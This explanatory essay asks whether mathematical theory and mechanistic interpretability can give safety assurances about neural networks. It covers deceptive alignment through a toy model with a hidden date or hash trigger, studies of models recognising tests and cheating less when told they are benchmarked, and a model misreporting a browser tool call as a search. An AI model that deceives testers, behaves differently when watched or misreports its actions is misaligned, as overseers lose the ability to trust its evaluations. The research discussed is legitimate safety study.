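# Can mathematics make neural networks understandable enough for AI safety?

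## Neural networks, interpretability and what safety asks of an explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers write a training procedure that sets the weights from examples, so the finished network may translate documents or write programs by a method that nobody designed. Interpretability is the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs. Its mechanistic branch tries to recover the computation itself from the numbers inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, sets the demanding standard that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. An explanation, in this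 sense, must describe how a network computes something in enough detail to yield predictions.

### How a network computes

The simplest design in wide use is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Its input is a list of numbers, x. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer then computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. The next layer does the same to h. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

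A simple network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. For inputs 3 and 5, the neurons compute 0 and 2, so the output is 2. For any two inputs, the output is the distance between them. The weights are the coefficients in these formulas, all 1 or −1, and they stay fixed after training. The 0 and 2 are activations, which the network computes from a particular input. Anyone can work out what this network does from its weights, but nobody can do so for a large network, even though its weights specify its behaviour just as completely.

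Chatbots are built on transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each token position then carries a running vector, which every layer adds to instead of replacing. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it scores the tokens so far for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds to the running vector a blend of information from those positions in those proportions. The MLP then processes each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, a table of weights converts the final running vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The attention proportions are activations, because the network computes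 them anew for each text, though much of the literature calls them "attention weights".

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an example; for a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Calculus gives the gradient, which is the slope of the average loss L with respect to each weight. Gradient descent then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times, and nothing in the procedure favours a network that computes its answers in a way people can follow.

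Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, so a neuron often does not stand for anything recognisable. Researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and for circuits, which are the parts of the network that carry out an identifiable piece of its computation.

### The safety questions

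Developers already publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use. *Risk Report* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and that expected harm from severe misalignment confined to particular contexts is low. A misaligned model pursues ends its developers did not intend. Evidence for the first claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, and the shortcomings of each. An explanation of the network could add to such arguments on three questions.

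One safety question is how often a model produces rare harmful outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines this as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where x is an input drawn from a distribution D, M is the model, and C is a test that returns 1 when an output is harmful and 0 otherwise. Training does little to push this probability to zero, because gradient descent lowers the average loss and very rare inputs barely affect that average. The probability matters because developers test on hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), while deployed models process billions a day.

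A model's failure rate can also change when its inputs differ from the training data, even if the model stays the same. If no input is more than k times as likely in real use as it was under D, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. That limit doesn't apply when someone is searching for a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Once they find an input that would naturally occur one time in a billion, they can use it every time.

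The hardest question is whether good behaviour in tests is deceptive. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training and tests but is disposed to behave differently when it judges that it can. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on work at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gives a toy example. A model checks each input for signs of the current year, does exactly what its developers want before 2032, and does something completely different from 2032 onwards. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. The trigger would be even harder to find if it depended on a hash function, which scrambles an input into a string that is quick to compute but hard to work backwards from. If the trigger is any input that hashes to a long run of zeros, testers may have no practical way to find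 one. Someone who examined the weights might still find the branch and remove it, and that possibility is much of the reason for wanting explanations.

### How far testing goes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n independent random samples include no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. A million samples without a failure therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A service with a failure rate just under that limit and a billion queries a day could still fail some 3,000 times daily. Testers would need about three billion samples without a failure to lower the limit to one in a billion.

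Even this modest conclusion holds only if the samples come independently from the same distribution as the inputs that matter, and if somebody notices the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, advises readers who see a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies when an automated grader reads a chatbot's answers.

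Testers can improve on blind sampling with importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the bad event more common. Each result is then multiplied by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one, so that the average stays correct. Wu and Hilton tried this on transformers of one, two and four layers, where "harm" meant that a particular token got the highest logit. They used 2³² runs of the model, about four billion, to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was allowed 2¹⁶ runs, about 65,000, and importance sampling gave the best estimates of any they tried. But it relies on finding inputs that set off the behaviour, and when the search fails, as with the hash trigger, the estimate tends to be zero.

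Jones and colleagues instead measured the probability that each query produces a bad answer, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. And if no sampled query comes close to a trigger, the ten highest values won't reflect that trigger.

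*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best answer so far to the complaint that tests are unrepresentative. They took real conversations with an older model and had the new one write the next reply. Across four releases they analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and their predicted rates of misbehaviour closely tracked the rates after release (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in the predicted rate at which the model used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They acknowledge that the method still can't assess tail risks. By the arithmetic above, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a million.

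Deception raises a different difficulty because it matters whether a model can tell a test from real use, and current models can. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a similar task and scored each by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5.

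Whether models act on the difference between tests and real use is less settled. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas a model trying to deceive its testers would aim to do better in tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's true purpose moved results substantially in one direction and naming a false purpose moved them substantially in the other. A week later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a quick experiment on Anthropic's newest public model. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the model's rate of cheating on a task from 34% to 7%. The same line had barely changed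 its predecessor's rate (57% to 53%). The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a gap in either direction makes test results an unreliable guide to behaviour in real use. The 3/n rule still applies to inputs that look like tests, but not to the other inputs that a reviewer wants to know about.

### Five kinds of mathematical claim

A mathematical result can in principle apply to inputs that nobody has sampled. How widely it applies depends on exactly what it establishes, and papers on neural networks make at least five kinds of claims that are easy to confuse.

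A guarantee for every input means that the output M(x) has a stated property for all x in a set X. For example, the output of the toy network above is never negative, because it is the sum of two numbers that ReLU keeps at zero or more, and testing could add nothing to that proof. With such a guarantee, a reviewer can conclude that no input in X will break the property, however rare it is, whoever chose it, and whether or not the model can recognise a test. The proof would fail for the 2032 model, provided X includes inputs from 2032. The reviewer must still judge whether X covers real use and whether the property captures the harm. "Never helps with a crime" is harder to define precisely than "never outputs a negative number".

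A proved bound on average accuracy is weaker. It guarantees that the network is right on at least, say, 99% of inputs from a distribution D. The reviewer can rely on that figure without the 5% risk of a lucky sample, but doesn't learn which inputs the network gets wrong, and these could be exactly the ones an attacker would pick. For accuracy on one distribution, the proof adds little, because a large sample gives nearly the same number for less work. But if D is a list of N equally likely inputs, a proved accuracy above 1 − 1/N guarantees that the network is right on every input, since even one error would bring the accuracy down to 1 − 1/N.

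Other results are theorems about idealised networks, such as those with infinitely many neurons per layer or with weights that are still random. Even if the proof is correct, a reviewer can conclude nothing from it about a particular product until someone shows that the product resembles the idealised network. Hilton's group started with random weights because they contain no learned structure to find, and he expects trained models to be much harder. A theorem of this kind is a reason to try a method on real networks, or a warning that some method cannot work in general.

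A calculated estimate without proof is a number that comes from an argument about the network's internals plus an assumption that nobody has verified. Wu and Hilton built one for their rare tokens. They recorded the activations just before the final table of weights for n inputs, split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined every first part with every second part to get n² synthetic samples. The trick extends the reach of 65,000 runs to events rarer than one in a billion, provided the two parts are independent. Uncorrelated parts need not be, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that on the same small transformers the method tends to overestimate rare events. Their replacement was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates cost the same, though for a cautious audit of catastrophic risk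 they suggest that a method which errs on the high side may be preferable. A reviewer should treat any such number as a forecast and ask for the forecaster's record on cases where somebody could afford to find out the truth. (The mechanistic estimates that the Alignment Research Center now pursues aim to drop the samples and work by deduction from the weights.)

The last type is the fitted geometric description, in which researchers collect activations and find a shape or direction that matches something of interest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical example. It fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations with weights fitted to examples, to tell test prompts from deployment prompts in six models. In each model, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A reviewer may conclude that information about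 testing was present in those activations for those prompts, but not that the network uses it, since probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues warn. Interventions can help show whether it does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which adding or removing a direction linked to test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, which shows that the direction matters on the inputs the experimenters tried. Researchers have no activations to fit for the newspaper from 2032, because no tester has managed to fake it.

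## The case for a mathematical theory of interpretability, and the case against it

One way to make claims about inputs that nobody has sampled would be to deduce them from a general mathematical theory of neural networks. The mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn (2023) argued for developing such a theory in the essay *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*.

Becker-Kahn notes that many people are putting hope and resources into low-level interpretability, which works upwards from weights and neurons. He argues that its biggest challenges will be working quickly and reliably on large models, and that meeting them may take much more sophisticated theory than anyone has. The last step is the weak one, because automation might extend small-scale methods to large models without new theory. Becker-Kahn doesn't argue that it couldn't, and relies instead on the record of mathematics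 in other fields.

He also raises the obvious objection that mathematics is slow. Finding correct statements and then proving them takes longer than engineers take to change their designs, and much longer than researchers take to collect informal observations. Mathematicians therefore tend to arrive late, adding rigour to something already known or building a narrow model of one observed effect. Becker-Kahn thinks the best applied mathematics may start this way but later produces abstractions that yield predictions nobody was looking for. Mathematicians often find those abstractions by following their taste, without asking what would be most useful.

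He admits that working by taste has a drawback. Mathematicians can't aim their subject at any question they like, because the practice "seeks out the questions that mathematics is best placed to answer". They could spend decades building a successful theory of the network properties that are pleasant to prove things about, without addressing whether a model is deceiving its testers.

### Two analogies

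Becker-Kahn's main analogy is algebraic topology, which assigns algebraic information to shapes. One of its founding intuitions is that a space has a hole if it has room for a sphere but not for the solid ball the sphere would enclose. Students who want to make this precise start with dull details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle.

The symbol [a, b, c] denotes a triangle with its corners in that order. Its boundary is [b, c] − [a, c] + [a, b], where the signs record the direction of travel along each edge. The boundary of an edge [a, b] is b − a, its end minus its start. So the boundary of the triangle's boundary is (c − b) − (c − a) + (b − a), which is zero. The same cancellation happens in every dimension, which lets us define a hole as a combination of pieces that has no boundary but is not itself the boundary of anything in the space. Three edges around a missing triangle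 are the simplest example. A computer can use this definition to count the holes in a shape that nobody can picture.

Becker-Kahn concludes from this that early theory needn't resemble what people eventually want to talk about, and that many early guesses about what to formalise will be wrong. Both points apply to toy models, the very small networks that researchers build to study one effect at a time. They also make early results hard to judge, because a theorem about a tiny network may be the equivalent of the triangle's boundary or a dead end, and nobody can tell which from the theorem alone.

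His other analogy is mathematical physics, where informal ideas from experiments led to mathematical frameworks that people then used to calculate new predictions. He points to the representation theory of Lie groups, the study of how continuous symmetries such as rotations can act on vectors. Physicists rely on it, but it matured because a large community of pure mathematicians worked on it and on neighbouring subjects, mostly for their own reasons. He adds that the predictive stage often consists of working through examples, with few new theorems.

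### Are trained networks natural enough?

Becker-Kahn points out a gap in the second analogy. Physics describes nature, which may lend itself to mathematics in a way that a large network trained by gradient descent does not. His programme depends on deep learning being "natural" enough for mathematics to describe at least some of its higher-level aspects. He wrote that he couldn't say how big a problem this was.

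One reader commented that the problem doesn't exist, because computation is physical and networks are as natural as anything else. The reader also doubted that the field needed new mathematics, since a well-known analysis of transformer circuits had used only existing tensor algebra. Becker-Kahn replied that by "natural" he meant not made by people, and that a new theorem about familiar objects such as matrices is still new mathematics. He is right about new mathematics, but neither definition of "natural" helps much, because a physical system can obey exact laws at the smallest scale and still have no simple description at the scale people care about.

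A commenter named Joseph, who trained small transformers on spatial tasks, put the difficulty better. He had worked in molecular systems biology, which studies natural systems but can't make predictions like those of Newtonian physics. Ecologists, he suggested, might predict a migration but not a species' population six months ahead. If mathematics describes networks no better than it describes cells, he wrote, "we might be in for a hard time". Unlike biologists, researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, and rerun it after changing any of them. That makes experiments easy, but it doesn't guarantee that the results will follow a compact law. Better evidence for such a law would come from separately trained networks that arrive at the same structure, especially if somebody had predicted it.

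Another commenter said that deep learning theory had so far been reactive and had produced no significant practical results, despite efforts to produce them. Becker-Kahn shared the concern but thought the previous five years had been better, citing among other examples the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how extremely wide networks train. The same commenter asked whether a successful theory would also help developers build more powerful systems. Becker-Kahn conceded that the two uses would be hard to separate, but argued that work this slow and academic gets little attention from companies or from safety researchers who expect powerful AI soon.

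Joseph also wanted theorists to start from existing toy models and extend their predictions to larger systems step by step. Becker-Kahn, who was less enthusiastic about these models than many of his readers, replied that a theorem about one of them is "not a toy version of the hard part of the problem", which concerns how intelligent systems think. He would still let mathematicians pursue such theorems, because forcing every project to show its relevance would stop them from asking the questions they most want answered.

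### What makes an explanation valid

A theory of interpretability also needs a definition of its subject. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offered one in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability* (2025). They start from the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. If that is right, it makes sense to ask how well a proposed explanation fits a model, which they call its Explanatory Faithfulness. An explanation has to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its output.

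An explanation of a network can predict every output correctly and still misdescribe the computation. For example, a toy network can get the distance between its two inputs by adding ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). A faithful explanation is that each neuron measures how far one input exceeds the other, so for inputs 3 and 5 the neurons hold 0 and 2. Saying that the network finds the larger input and subtracts the smaller also predicts every output, but it wrongly implies that the network picks out the 5 along the way. Only the faithful explanation predicts that if an engineer deletes the second neuron, the network will output zero whenever x₂ is larger.

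The distinction matters for detecting deception. The description "it does what its developers want" fits everything the 2032 model outputs before that year. But the model has to check each input for the date, and a step-by-step explanation would have to account for that check even in 2026. In practice, explanations of large networks are approximate, and a small enough date check could fall within the error that researchers tolerate.

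Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and can be refuted by experiment. A probe that only correlates with a behaviour fails the causal requirement. They argue that interpretability can succeed only if the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. This is the conjecture that, roughly, people can understand the explanations networks contain. Becker-Kahn's worry about naturalness thus reappears as an explicit assumption. They also regard interpretability as an odd kind of natural science, because it runs experiments on artificial, purely mathematical objects. On that view, a network being a well-defined function doesn't mean that people can understand it by deduction.

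Researchers haven't agreed on this framework. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) instead proposes four symmetries, expressed in category theory, and hypothesises that a model is interpretable for a given human user when it satisfies them. This definition makes interpretability a relation between a model and a person, so the same network might be interpretable to an expert and opaque to everyone else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the explanation is in the network whether or not anyone has read it. A theorem that a model "is interpretable" would mean different things under the two accounts, so a safety reviewer would need to know which one the theorem uses.

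### Tsimerman's case for high assurance

The best-known advocate of mathematics for AI safety is now Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto number theorist who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports his view that mathematicians can help us understand how systems of AI agents behave, and can prove that these systems won't act in unintended ways. Because the risk is so large, he says, "we need a very high level of assurance". In his opinion article *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundations in a precise, reproducible and rigorous way.

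High stakes are a good reason to want proofs, but they don't make proofs possible. Tsimerman also speaks of systems of agents, and an engineer could prove that such a system never moves money without a human signature by restricting what the agents can reach, without knowing what goes on inside them. Proving that an agent won't try to talk the human into signing would require facts about the network. Tsimerman is interested in those too, and in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he asks how anyone could extract what a neural net has learned and how it makes decisions from the "pile of numbers" inside it. He also says that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working without the answers.

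He and others have founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute to look for these ideas. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports initial funding of US$10 million and a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop advanced models. The first full research semester begins in January 2027. The University of Sydney hosted the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's six-week programme, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, in November and December 2025.

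In 2023, Becker-Kahn told Joseph that he hadn't made progress and that the theory was "a sort of plan B". Too few people were working on it, he said, and those who tried would struggle to find secure jobs while results were years away. The new programmes address this complaint by supplying people and money, but not the many years of work by experienced researchers that he thought the theory would need. He called it a bet that could succeed only if powerful AI was a long way off. Tsimerman, by contrast, treats the work as a race, and his institute will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow.

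### The pragmatic alternative

Other researchers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulties. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research are unlikely to give highly reliable assurance about very capable systems. Finding a deceptive mechanism is informative, but researchers who find none may have missed one, because their tools always leave part of the network unexplained. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests can provide that reliability either, and he recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

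In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large networks to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour scientists can't usefully reduce to the interactions of small parts. They doubt that anyone could compress the workings of a model that may occupy a terabyte into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They favour working from the top down, starting with patterns that are spread across many neurons and correspond to something recognisable.

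In late 2025 Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems that bear directly on safety. It would judge progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. To study hidden aims, for instance, researchers might train a secret aim into a model and test whether a method can uncover it. If a simple method, such as asking the model, works as well as an elaborate one, they use the simple method. Testing methods on proxy tasks guards against a real failure in the field, where researchers admire an explanation without checking whether it is useful.

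Defenders of theory can reply that proxy tasks have the limits of any test. If a method uncovers 50 planted aims out of 50, it works on aims that people know how to plant, but an aim that arose by itself in a more capable model might look different. The pragmatists would mostly accept this, since Nanda doesn't promise high reliability. The two camps disagree about whether any method could achieve high reliability, and whether a small chance of success justifies years of work that may yield nothing usable in the meantime.

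Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about complexity applies to the ambitious aim of accounting for every part of a network, not to mathematics in general. Physicists, for example, have a top-down law that relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature without following individual molecules. Becker-Kahn hoped for a mathematical description of "at least some higher-level aspects" of networks, which Hendrycks and Hiscott could consistently welcome. But a high-level law usually describes typical behaviour, and a rare trigger is not typical. The theory that is easiest to obtain may therefore be the least useful against a deliberately hidden failure.

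### Fast proofs and missing statements

Becker-Kahn's first worry was that proof is slow, but in 2026 that stopped being true in much of mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results on well-known open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?*. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that the company's agents did the same for the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents found errors in it, most of them minor.

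In both computer-checked projects, though, people had stated and proved the theorem long before the checking began. Fermat stated his Last Theorem in the seventeenth century. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, and mathematicians were still discovering exceptions in the 1970s. Working out what to prove was a large part of the work, and for neural networks it has barely begun.

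Even with an AI prover, a safety reviewer would need a precise statement to prove. Nobody can yet prove that "this model never deceives its users", because nobody has defined deception in terms of weights and activations. Ordinary software is easier to verify because its programmers can often say exactly what it should do. For a neural network, the reviewer could instead try to prove that, on inputs drawn from a distribution D, a test C flags an output with probability below one in a billion. This statement is precise once someone has chosen D and C, and in principle a computer could settle it by running every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, so a practical proof must exploit some structure in the weights that keeps the probability low.

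That structure may not lead to a proof that takes little compute, even when the statement is true. Jason Gross, who works on proofs about networks, gave an example in AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). Directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost certainly be close to perpendicular, which helps a network keep its features apart. The obvious way to confirm this for a particular set of directions is to compare every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million directions. Gross says that anything faster would require either progress on open problems in theoretical computer science or directions chosen by some systematic rule. He suggests that researchers may have to rearrange networks so that what now works on average works systematically. So far he has met no "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs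 up. However, the proof would be about the rearranged network, so a developer would have to deploy that network for the proof to apply.

Fast provers can still help with the search for statements. Becker-Kahn expected many early guesses about what to formalise to be wrong, and in 2023 each wrong guess could take up months of a mathematician's time. An AI system that derives the consequences of a definition in a day lets mathematicians discard wrong guesses much sooner. AI may come to propose the definitions as well. Tsimerman, quoted in Quanta Magazine, expects it to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. People would still have to decide whether a proposed definition captures the harm they fear. A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, so a reviewer needn't trust the model that produced it. But the checker can't detect when a theorem is weaker than the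 safety guarantee it appears to give.

Terence Tao says the new bottleneck is explanation. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he describes 100,000-line proofs that computers can verify but "no one understands". Such a proof might be acceptable as a guarantee about one fixed model, if people understand the theorem's statement and trust the checker. The problem is more serious for a theory, because developers replace their models every few months, and proving a theorem about one set of weights doesn't show that it holds for the next. If researchers understood why the theorem held for one model, they would have some idea of whether it held for its replacement.

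## Algebra: networks that learn modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining networks trained on small algebra problems, where mathematicians already know the rule the network has to learn. The best-studied problem is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. On a clock with p hours, numbered 0 to p − 1, the answer to a + b is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. On a seven-hour clock, 3 + 5 = 1.

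*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours (p = 113). The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate token, so nothing in its input indicates that 5 comes after 4. It still learned to answer nearly all the unseen questions correctly, and the researchers worked out how from its weights and activations.

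### Adding by rotation

The network adds numbers by adding angles. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and the circle takes care of the remainder because a full turn leads back to the start. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding table, which holds the vector for each token, converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles at a few frequencies.
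2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last tables of weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), using one more identity, and add up the scores from the different frequencies.

The logit for c is therefore roughly a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Each term equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. For 3 + 5 on the seven-hour clock, the scores are:

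| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. Using all three frequencies widens the gap to 3.5, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

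On the 113-hour clock, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only 0.0015, so a network would need enormous weights to give that answer a high probability. It could use up to 56 frequencies, but the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would lead by about 2.4.

Some of the evidence for this explanation is how well the formulas fit. The sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits, and 433 of the 512 MLP neurons closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Stronger evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers delete part of a network's computation and measure the effect. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Deleting everything else cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest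 was mostly noise. The researchers also found ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that seemed to carry the answer. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them left the network worse than random guessing.

### Sudden generalisation

The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the test questions. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this delayed jump in *Grokking*, the paper that gave it its name.

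Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look for progress before the jump in test accuracy. At points during training, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies kept in its logits, and how well it did on the training questions with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it built the rotation circuit, while its loss on the test questions hardly moved. Then it shed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, because the rotation circuit can produce the answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks' test accuracy never jumped.

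Such measurements would be useful to anyone worried about dangerous abilities appearing without warning, because ordinary tests missed steady progress over thousands of training passes. But the researchers had to finish training before they knew which frequencies to track, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, reports that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

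Delayed generalisation also occurs outside algebra. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algebraic tasks. They attribute it to how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights.

### From clocks to shuffles

The numbers on a clock form a group under clock addition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, where (ab)c always equals a(bc), one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another example is S₅, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Here ab means doing rearrangement b and then rearrangement a, and the order matters, unlike in clock addition.

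A representation ρ of a group assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For the clock, each frequency k gives a different representation, in which the matrix for a rotates the plane by 2πka/p. Irreducible representations are the ones that don't break down into smaller ones, and each finite group has a limited list of them. For S₅ the list includes the sign representation, which assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, and the "standard" representation, which uses four-by-four matrices.

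In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn any finite group this way. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For the clock's rotations, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

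The researchers tested the proposal on a network with one hidden layer trained on S₅. Its embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the standard representation. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and deleting the remainder did not hurt performance. They could also recover the matrix ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden activations, and deleting its standard-representation component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

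They also wanted to know whether separately trained networks end up alike, which would be evidence of a general law. Across seven groups, every network they examined fitted the same family of algorithms. But 50 networks trained on S₅ from different random starting weights differed in which representations they used and how many. Someone who had worked out one of these networks would know what kind of algorithm to look for in the next, but would still have to work out which representations it used.

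### Representations or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the network uses a different algorithm. They found no sign that it multiplies matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are just single numbers.

Their account starts from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the group. The 24 shuffles that keep the card in position 5 in place form a subgroup of S₅. The 24 that move it to position 2 form a coset, which is a shifted copy of the subgroup. The cosets for positions 1 to 5 divide the 120 shuffles into five equal sets.

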